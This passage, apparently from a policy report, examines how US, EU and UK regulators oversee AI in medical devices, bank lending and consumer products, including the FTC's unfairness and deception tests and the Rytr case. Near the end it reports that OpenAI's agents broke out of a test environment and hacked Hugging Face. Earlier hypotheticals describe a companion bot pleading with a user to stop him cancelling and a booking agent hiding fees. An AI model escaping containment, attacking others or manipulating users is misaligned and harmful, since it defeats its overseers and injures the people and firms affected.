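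Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorization. Of those 43, 22 had no report or notice, so a regulator who relied on these two public sources would have had no warning of those recalls. Some of them may have followed a company's own tests, and the researchers matched records by name, so they probably missed a few. Makers of 552 of the devices were eligible to send the FDA grouped summaries of certain malfunctions instead of individual reports, which leaves less detail to search.

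Ren and colleagues also found that 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, against 2.6 percent of those with one. This might mean that weak testing lets faulty products through, but the difference is based on only 30 recalls. The FDA can require better evidence before a device is sold, which matters more for AI if reports after the sale miss gradual failures.

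The European Union and the United Kingdom also start from the manufacturer's intended purpose for a product, and EU law leaves out general-purpose and wellbeing software. But the EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. In 2017 its Court of Justice held that a program is a device if it checks a patient's own data for drug interactions, whereas the FDA lists drug-interaction alerts for professionals as outside its remit. The hospital assistant in the chest-pain example would therefore probably be a device in the EU and the UK, though the general chatbot probably would not. EU manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents, which comes closer to catching a model that is getting worse, if somebody counts its errors.

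### The committee on AI therapy

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools. Speakers from the public presented evidence that general chatbots can harm vulnerable users, but the FDA's questions were about products that companies intend as treatment.

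FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the agency asked committee members to consider, a therapy program built on a large language model. A doctor would prescribe it to adults with major depression who were not in therapy, and they would use it alone at home.

The committee thought such a program could bring help to people who now get none, especially in rural areas. It also saw a risk that the program would miss signs of suicidal thinking, give unsafe advice or encourage dependence. Members wanted a clinician to examine each patient first and agree on a plan for worsening symptoms. They wanted trials to compare the program with something better than a waiting list and to count the dangerous signs it missed. They also wanted the maker to watch for declining performance and overuse after release, and to give patients and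 clinicians a clear way to report harm. This monitoring and reporting would address part of the gap Babic and colleagues found, but only for authorized devices.

The committee became more cautious as the FDA took the doctor out of the example. Members would consider sale without a prescription only for people with mild depression and an existing diagnosis. They thought it much riskier for the program to diagnose depression by itself, and riskiest for it to diagnose and treat several conditions. They said they were very uncomfortable with unsupervised use by children and adolescents.

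Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research organization, argued that the line between wellness and treatment does not fit how people use these products, since a user with a mild problem can quickly reach a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which sells a wellness chatbot called Ash, replied in effect that existing rules already control the main risks of such products. Zuckerman's objection is stronger when it comes to detecting harm, because a company chooses its claims before the sale, and a user's condition can change afterwards without bringing the product under the FDA's authority.

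The committee could only advise. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, reports that the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorizations by September 2026 and still included no generative AI product for a mental-health condition. The agency had cleared a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia that July, but the program is not conversational.

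On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper covering all generative AI medical devices and asked for comments on testing them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach but does not want it applied to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

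*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, hospitals and companies sent in hundreds of comments, and that the FDA had yet to develop its policy in early November. A chatbot that advises a man alone at home about chest pain would rank as high risk on both proposed measures, but the FDA would apply them only if the company had intended the chatbot for medical use.

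## Finance and its outside AI suppliers

The FDA usually learns of a faulty device because somebody files a report, but bank supervisors can inspect banks themselves. Their examiners visit most banks every 12 to 18 months and work at the largest ones year-round. They can read loan files, board minutes and the documentation for computer models. A bank cannot refuse by citing company policy, as ConAgra did in Georgia, because obstructing an examination is a federal crime. Supervisors therefore have a fair chance of finding a bad AI system before anybody complains.

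### Bank examination

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of state-chartered banks with state agencies, which oversee about 79 percent of American banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers.

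All four federal agencies told the GAO that they would typically review AI as part of wider examinations of a firm's soundness, computer systems or legal compliance, according to Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025). By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Between examinations, a bank must report a serious breach to its regulator within 36 hours, according to Pape's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026). That requirement should include a break-in by an AI agent.

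Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often examiners spot a faulty model. Examiners may also be doing less about what they find. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to formally criticize a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### One refused loan

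Suppose a bank's scoring model turns down a woman's application for a $9,000 car loan. The refusal is an *adverse action* under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bank must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the bank cannot simply answer that she failed to reach the qualifying score (text reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*).

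The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes one way to choose the reasons. The bank compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and picks the factors with the largest gaps. With an invented scorecard and a pass mark of 350, the comparison might look like this:

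| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card balances | 40 | 95 | 55 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Income | 120 | 110 | None |
| Total | 240 | 350 | 110 |

The bank would probably list card balances, time in job and length of residence. It might add the recent applications, but the commentary discourages giving more than four reasons. The woman can now correct a mistake, such as an out-of-date address. The notice also names the federal agency that oversees the lender, so she knows where to complain.

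An applicant denied credit does not learn how much each factor counted or where the bank set the pass mark. The bank may list "length of residence" as a reason without explaining that hers was too short. If the bank bought her rental history from a reporting company, it has to name that company, but her rights differ if it got the record another way, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

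The scorecard makes this easy because each factor has its own points. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another, so the bank has to estimate what each one contributed, and two reasonable methods can produce different lists. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to the scorecard comparison, which is hard to check when there is no scorecard. It would be harder still if the bank asked a language model to read her file and recommend a decision. The model could write a fluent explanation that had little to do with what produced its recommendation, but the rule requires the lender to give the factors it "actually considered or scored".

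In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that lenders using AI must still give specific principal reasons when they deny credit. It withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law center, notes that lenders still have this duty because the withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The woman would then see the inputs left off the list of reasons, but not how the model treated anyone else.

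### Discrimination and the CFPB

A lender could send accurate notices to every applicant while its model refused far more Black applicants than white ones with the same ability to repay. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An examiner could look for a racial gap in refusals by comparing thousands of files. But Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race except for home loans, so for other loans examiners have had to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

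Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has no longer recognised *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on one group without a good enough business reason. The CFPB had already stopped using the idea in examinations and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A scoring model will rarely contain such evidence, because it can learn from data that stand in for race without being given an applicant's race.

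The CFPB argues that the lending act never permitted a test based on effects, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which still covers home loans. Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, called the new rule "an open invitation" to large companies to discriminate and hopes the courts will reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. The bureau's legal argument is serious, but if it wins, examiners will have little reason to make the statistical comparison that could expose a biased model.

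The bureau has also scaled back its ambitions. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but litigation delayed the dismissals. That July, Congress cut its budget cap by almost half. The CFPB (2025) announced that it was reducing enforcement, partly because its work overlaps with that of other federal agencies and the states. The overlap is smallest for online lenders without a bank charter. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not routinely examine these lenders, so when the CFPB doesn't either, the state regulator may be their only examiner.

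The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before, and changed its complaint portal, saying that credit-repair firms and social media influencers were abusing it, as Berry reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026). If the bureau is right, genuine complaints about lending models are now harder to find. The bureau will also stop publishing consumers' own accounts of what happened, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Its staff can still read them, but outside researchers will no longer be able to search them for patterns the staff have missed.

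### Guidance on model risk

From 2011, federal guidance told banks how to control the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice as keeping an inventory of models, testing each one before its first use, having independent experts challenge it, and comparing its predictions with what happened, a check that the FDA's device reports don't allow.

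Even so, the comparison works better for loans a bank made than for loans it refused. A bank soon learns when a borrower stops paying, but it does not normally learn that someone it refused would have paid, unless it can see how that person handled a loan from another lender. A model that is too strict with one group can therefore look accurate for years.

The new model risk guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which excludes most banks. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies rescinded the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

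The agencies' guidance does not cover generative models or AI agents. The agencies explained in a footnote that both are too new and changing too fast, and left banks to control them through their general risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this as leaving banks with their ordinary duties, and notes that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on AI. The guidance therefore covers an older machine-learning model that scores a car loan application, but not a language model that reads the applicant's file and recommends a refusal.

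The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its own examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence," in keeping with a recent executive order. It covers credit decisions, payments and market activities, and directs examiners' attention to what a system is allowed to do. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

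Examiners can use the OCC's framework to decide what to ask banks, but it sets no new requirements for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, an advocacy group, says the framework ignores the fair-lending risk when an algorithm denies credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework notes that AI leaves a bank's legal duties unchanged, but that is little help in finding a biased model.

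State supervisors have a separate playbook, published in September 2026, that sets out questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on AI agents, as Pape reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

### The supplier behind the lender

Many lenders buy their models from vendors, so a bank may be unable to show an examiner a model's code, data or methods. The April guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold these, but still calls for the bank to understand the product and monitor its results. The Bank Service Company Act also lets federal banking agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

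The NCUA has no equivalent power over outside suppliers. Most financial regulators told the GAO in 2025 that their authority over AI was sufficient, but the GAO singled out this gap, according to Orrick (2025). If 300 credit unions bought the same loan-scoring software, the NCUA could visit each one, read the contract and collect the scores. But if the scores looked wrong, it could not make the software company produce its training data or its tests.

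Congress gave the NCUA this power before 2000, when regulators feared that old software would fail, and let it lapse at the end of 2001. The GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider granting it again, and found that Congress had not done so by February 2025. Opponents in the credit-union industry have objected mainly to the cost. The NCUA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* offers credit unions material to help them check vendors themselves, but a small credit union has far less leverage than a federal agency if a vendor declines to answer its questions.

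The United Kingdom regulates some suppliers directly. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can set rules for these companies and gather information from them. The companies must test themselves against disaster scenarios, report incidents and accept reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

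Some of the four sell AI models through their clouds, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin expects further designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

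The British regime would help most if a supplier's failure disrupted several banks at once. Its rules concern resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers from attack. A loan-scoring model that runs reliably but wrongly refuses thousands of people is a different problem, which British regulators would still look for mainly through the lenders.

### When many firms sell at once

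Examiners look at one firm at a time, so they can miss a danger that arises only when many firms do the same thing. Suppose 20 funds each hold $2 billion of the same corporate bonds, and all take risk advice from the same AI model. Buyers will normally take $5 billion of these bonds a day. Any one fund could sell everything within a day, so an examiner would reasonably call its plan to sell safe. But if the model reacts to bad economic news by advising all 20 to sell, they will try to sell $40 billion at once, which is eight days of normal buying, and the price will fall sharply.

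Funds have sold together without modern AI. In August 2007, several funds that traded shares by computer suffered heavy losses within days, apparently because they held similar positions and one or more of them began selling. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo did not have the funds' records, so they inferred what had probably happened by simulating a trading strategy on market prices.

Regulators now have better records of trades. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, officials needed nearly five months to publish a full account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then required the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order for American shares and options from the moment a broker receives it. Investigators could use it to establish which firms had sold and in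 what sequence, but it would not show them that the firms had taken advice from the same model. It also does not cover the corporate bonds in the example.

In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the treasury secretary, is responsible for dangers of this kind. Its research arm, the Office of Financial Research, can collect data from financial firms, by subpoena if necessary. The council can also use the confidential filings in which large hedge funds report their borrowing and investments to the SEC. These filings could show that the 20 funds held similar bonds, but they are designed to measure positions and debts, so they do not identify the model that might make the funds sell.

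Bank supervisors cannot fill that gap with their own guidance. The April document recommends looking at the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, but only within a single bank. Regulators are nonetheless stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a speech on the subject, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth on AI in a year.

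The European Union has a more useful starting point because its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and give them to supervisors, who can count how many firms depend on one supplier. British and EU regulators have also agreed to share information about critical suppliers, according to RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight*. But a contract does not show whether a bank uses a model to sell bonds or to summarize meetings, and only the first use could set off a rush to sell.

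Firms that share a model don't necessarily act alike. They can give it different data and instructions, and a fund has a commercial reason to avoid trading like everybody else. The risk depends on how many firms let the same model decide when to sell, and how quickly they act on it. American regulators could ask large funds about this on a form they already file. The answers would go out of date whenever a supplier updated its model, but they would show the council which firms to call first when prices started to fall.

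## Which injuries count under consumer-protection law

In the United States, AI products that are not vehicles, medical devices or financial services mostly fall to the FTC. No regulator examines the maker of a homework chatbot, for example, the way the OCC examines a national bank. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy, so the FTC rarely has to argue that such a product is within its remit. It has to show that the company misled people or injured them in a way the law recognises.

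### The unfairness test

The FTC must prove all three parts of the test. The practice must injure consumers substantially, or be likely to. Consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury. The practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury.

The FTC once used a looser standard. From 1964 it also considered whether a practice offended public policy or was unethical, and in the 1970s it used that latitude to act against conduct it disliked. An FTC history of the doctrine describes this as a misuse of the agency's power, and the FTC's actions alarmed Congress. The FTC (1980) responded with a letter to two senators that put consumer injury first. Congress wrote the injury test into the statute in 1994.

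Substantial injury usually means lost money. A health or safety risk can count too, even before anyone gets hurt. The FTC's example was a company that gave away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get them. Trivial or speculative harm does not count.

The second part of the test exists because the FTC prefers to let customers protect themselves by comparing products and avoiding bad ones. It steps in mainly when a seller obstructs that choice. In one case, a firm's servicemen took household furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or parts. A seller can also exploit people who are unusually easy to influence, for example by promoting fake cures to cancer patients.

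The third part of the test is whether the practice does more harm than good overall. The FTC also counts the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate, so an AI company can argue that a ban would hold back useful products. The result depends heavily on which benefits the FTC counts. In its 2014 unfairness case against Apple over purchases that children had made inside apps, the majority weighed only the benefits of Apple's billing practice, not the convenience of the app store as a whole. A chatbot company would much prefer that the FTC count all of its chatbot's benefits.

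### The deception test

The FTC (1983) treats a company's statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC judges advertising by how a reasonable customer would understand it, which protects companies from far-fetched complaints. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery can use the name without being deceptive. If a company aims its advertising at children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. A disclaimer in small print will not necessarily correct a misleading headline.

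Deception is usually much easier to prove than unfairness. The FTC doesn't have to find a victim, because it treats a material falsehood as likely to injure people, and it doesn't have to weigh the harm against benefits. It presumes that a company's express claims are material, and generally treats information about safety or cost the same way. Exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously is usually allowed.

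### Small losses and emotional harm

In a footnote to its 1980 letter, the FTC accepted that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". If the FTC learns of such losses, it may add them together. A pricing program that takes a dollar a month from each of two million customers can therefore meet the first part of the unfairness test, even though no customer has lost enough to hire a lawyer.

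The second passage works against consumers. The FTC wrote that emotional impact and "other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Its example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs, so the FTC was mainly promising not to police taste. But the wording is broad enough to cover grief, fear and dependence. Another footnote says emotional harm might count in an extreme case where someone could clearly demonstrate a tangible injury, and compares this with the law against debt collectors who harass people with late-night calls.

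The statute refers only to substantial injury, so a court or a later commission could give emotional harm more weight. The FTC has occasionally done so. In 2015 it settled an unfairness case against the operator of a "revenge porn" website, whose victims had suffered mainly humiliation and harassment. But a settlement does not bind a court, and TechFreedom (2022), an advocacy group that wanted the FTC to be cautious about subjective harms, pointed out that the agency had very rarely litigated cases based on them.

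### Four AI products

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for teenagers as "independently tested to block all talk of self-harm", but nobody has tested it. This is the easiest of the four cases because the company has made an express, false claim about safety. The FTC can act before any teenager is harmed.

The FTC has already won a settlement over untested claims. DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" without checking whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's, according to the FTC (2024). The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. All five commissioners supported the case.

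A company can reduce this risk by promising less, much as the maker of a wellness app can avoid FDA regulation by wording its claims carefully. Promising nothing does not fully protect the company, because the FTC holds that selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. But the FTC would then have to prove what customers thought the company was promising.

In the second case, an AI agent, a program that takes actions for its user, books hotel rooms and adds a $4 service charge to each booking. It shows the customer only the total. Over 300,000 bookings, the company collects $1.2 million. Concealing a cost is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers about what they are paying for. The practice is probably also unfair, because the combined loss is substantial, customers cannot avoid a charge they cannot see, and hiding it does not benefit them.

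The company could not defend itself by showing that no employee told the agent to hide the fee, because the FTC does not have to prove an intent to deceive. The result might differ if a hotel had concealed the fee and the agent had failed to spot it. The hotel would then be the obvious target, unless the agent's maker had promised to find every fee.

The third product is a companion bot, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. Suppose a widower pays $20 a month for one and talks to it every evening for a year. When he tries to cancel, it sends messages pleading with him to stay. He keeps paying for another six months, sleeps badly and sees less of his friends.

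The 1980 rule makes it hard to rely on his distress alone, so the FTC's lawyers would look for a more tangible injury. They might start with the $120 he paid after trying to leave, which would add up to a large sum if thousands of customers did the same. They might also argue that lost sleep and isolation are health risks. The company would reply that he could have closed the app at any time. The FTC could answer that the pleading messages were meant to stop him, and compare them with the pressure that sellers of fake cures put on cancer patients.

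Such a case could succeed, but mainly because the man paid for a subscription. If the bot were free, he might be just as unhappy, but the FTC would have a weaker case. Families have sued chatbot companies over much more serious injuries, including suicides, which are easier to recognise as harm.

In the last case, a chatbot tells a student that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1920 instead of 1919, and she loses a mark on a test. Her injury is trivial, and the rule about small harms helps only if each person has lost something. Most people who believe the wrong date lose nothing. The company also has not deceived her about its product if it clearly warned her that the chatbot makes mistakes.

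The case would change if the company had deliberately steered the answer. In July, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposal under which AI companies could be acting deceptively if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company might avoid the problem by being truthful about its model's aims. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the proposal extends deception from what companies claim about a product to how they design it.

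An honest mistake and a deliberate distortion could then produce the same sentence on the student's screen, but only the distortion would break the law. The FTC would have to use its compulsory powers to tell them apart, because the difference would be in the company's training instructions.

### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. For $29 a month, subscribers got unlimited drafts in 43 categories, including emails, blog posts and, until 2024, customer reviews. For a review, the user entered a product name or some keywords and picked a tone, and the program wrote a detailed review, often with specific facts the user had not supplied.

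In September 2024 the FTC, then chaired by Lina Khan, alleged that Rytr had given subscribers the means to deceive other people, and that it had acted unfairly by offering a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the case, arguing that the service was likely to be used for misleading reviews and that the injury to shoppers was foreseeable.

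Rytr had already withdrawn the feature, and it settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews. The FTC (2024) made the order final in December by three votes to two.

Ferguson (2024), one of the two dissenters, concentrated on the first charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Courts have long held companies liable for supplying others with the means to deceive. Some of these companies sold goods that were deceptive in themselves, like clothing with false wool labels, and others wrote misleading sales material for people further down a pyramid scheme to repeat. Rytr had done neither, and its tool could also help an honest customer write an honest review.

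Ferguson accepted that a supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses can be liable, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. A court applied this reasoning to a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to a firm it knew was misleading buyers about who had made the clocks. Without a knowledge requirement, Ferguson argued, the makers of pencils and typewriters would be breaking the law too. He also thought that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write threatened free speech.

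The other dissenter, Holyoak (2024), disputed the unfairness charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. The complaint did not identify any posted Rytr review, so Holyoak considered the injury speculative. Holyoak also argued that the majority had ignored the benefits. For example, a dog owner who reads an AI draft about shampoo might remember that the shampoo made the dog shed more, and write a more useful review.

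The dissenters' view prevailed after the change of administration. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes Rytr as the first case where the agency acted on that instruction.

On December 22, 2025, Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador voted to cancel the settlement, with Rytr's consent. They were the only members of the five-seat commission at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) largely repeats the two dissents and adds that an order not based on a violation protects nobody.

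When the FTC (2025) announced that it was dismissing its settlement with an AI company, its consumer-protection director said the agency would target "fraud and tangible consumer harm". The agency also wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets this as a shift in enforcement from the tool to whoever posts the review.

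The dissenters had the better argument on the evidence, although the comparison with pencils is weak. A pencil maker has no records showing that one customer wrote 10,000 reviews, and it is hard to think of an honest shopper who needs that many. But the FTC had Rytr's records, and it could have demanded that the 24 heaviest users explain what they did with the drafts, or searched review sites for matching text. Proof that users were posting fake reviews, and that Rytr had reason to know, would have satisfied Ferguson's test.

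The knowledge requirement also gives developers a reason not to look closely at how customers use their products, because any evidence of misuse they find could make them liable. A "reason to know" standard weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

### How the FTC gets information

AI companies don't routinely file accident reports with the FTC, and the FTC has no examiners who visit them. It learns of problems from complaints, the press, other agencies and its staff's research. It can then compel information in two main ways.

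The first is an industry study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. This makes studies useful for finding harms that nobody has reported yet. The FTC's inquiry into seven chatbot companies is a study of this kind. To question ten or more companies, the FTC generally needs White House clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so it often stops at nine.

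The FTC's studies can be slow. The agency sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's report in September 2024. A chatbot study that took as long would describe products their makers had since replaced several times.

The second is a *civil investigative demand*, a subpoena-like order for documents, written answers or testimony. The FTC can issue one to investigate possible violations before it files any lawsuit. The commission must first pass a resolution describing the investigation, and a commissioner must sign the demand. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

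The FTC can usually send these demands to anyone who holds relevant evidence, including some organisations it could not sue. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported in October 2026 that the agency was seeking information and testimony from AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whom the FTC cannot reach

Congress left several kinds of organisation outside the FTC's power to enforce Section 5, mostly because another regulator already oversaw them.

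| Outside the FTC's enforcement | Who may act instead |
|---|---|
| Banks, savings associations and federal credit unions | Their federal supervisors |
| Airlines | The Department of Transportation |
| Telephone companies, when acting as common carriers | The Federal Communications Commission |
| Insurers, to the extent that state law regulates them | State insurance commissioners |
| Most nonprofit organisations | State attorneys general |

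The nonprofit exemption matters most for chatbots. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight. The FTC would probably have had no authority over the charity, but it might have been able to act against the company that ran the software if that company had misled people or its conduct had met the unfairness test.

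The same distinction partly fills a gap in finance. The company that sells loan-scoring software to 300 credit unions is not itself a credit union, so the FTC can investigate it even though the NCUA cannot. But the FTC would need a reason to suspect a problem, and the examiners who might notice odd scores work for the NCUA.

The FTC's authority extends to foreign companies whose practices injure American consumers, but a developer with no office or assets in the United States can often ignore its demands.

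### State attorneys general

Every state has its own consumer-protection law, often modelled on Section 5, and an attorney general who enforces it. Most attorneys general can issue investigative demands much like the FTC's. They are using these older laws against AI products marketed as substitutes for licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Its leading example is Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, whose customers talk to AI characters. Miller (2026), in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*, reports that speakers at an August 2026 conference said states were also applying consumer and privacy law to incidents such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

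Some state consumer-protection laws are broader than federal law. Many let injured customers sue for damages, which the FTC Act does not, so a case can go ahead even when officials are busy or uninterested. Courts in Illinois and Connecticut have kept the unfairness factors that the FTC adopted in 1964, which include whether conduct is unethical or oppressive. An attorney general in either state could argue that a companion bot's pleading messages were oppressive, and the case would depend less on putting a monetary value on the user's distress.

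Other state laws have been narrower. New York's main consumer statute covered only deception until a law signed in December 2025 added unfair and abusive practices. Customers' protection can therefore depend on where they live, though companies often change a product nationwide once one large state objects.

The FTC's proposal on steered answers could weaken some newer state laws. The agency argues that federal law overrides Colorado's AI act where the two conflict, because complying with the act might lead a company to distort its model's answers. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the FTC that it was wrong to suggest that companies might violate Section 5 by obeying state AI laws. The proposal targets laws written for AI, so the general statutes that attorneys general use against chatbots seem less likely to be overridden.

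### Khan, Ferguson and the tool

When the FTC announced the Rytr complaint, Khan said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". On this view, the agency can act against a dangerous AI product under Section 5 without waiting for Congress to pass a law that mentions AI. But Khan does not consider existing law sufficient, and in October 2026 she called on Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

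In the Rytr dissent, Ferguson wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI", although the FTC could punish people who use it to lie, cheat or steal. Two days later, in a speech to consumer-protection officials, Ferguson (2024) said the agency should pursue deceptions such as faked celebrity endorsements and misleading AI-made product videos. Ferguson also voted for the DoNotPay case, so the two chairs agree about companies that lie about their own AI. They disagree about how much evidence of injury the FTC needs before it acts, and about when a developer is responsible for what its customers do.

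Ferguson's tone changed after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, because this could shield companies from blame. Ferguson argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what somebody told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this the administration's clearest message so far on liability for agents.

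The remark fits the Rytr dissent because both place responsibility on whoever directs the tool. That was the subscriber in Rytr's case and OpenAI in the Hugging Face hack, since OpenAI was running the agents itself. Ferguson also told the Reuters audience that it was too early for new laws, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports his doubts about AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions.

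In 2024 Ferguson and Holyoak could object that nobody had shown any harm, but by late 2026 there was a real break-in to investigate.

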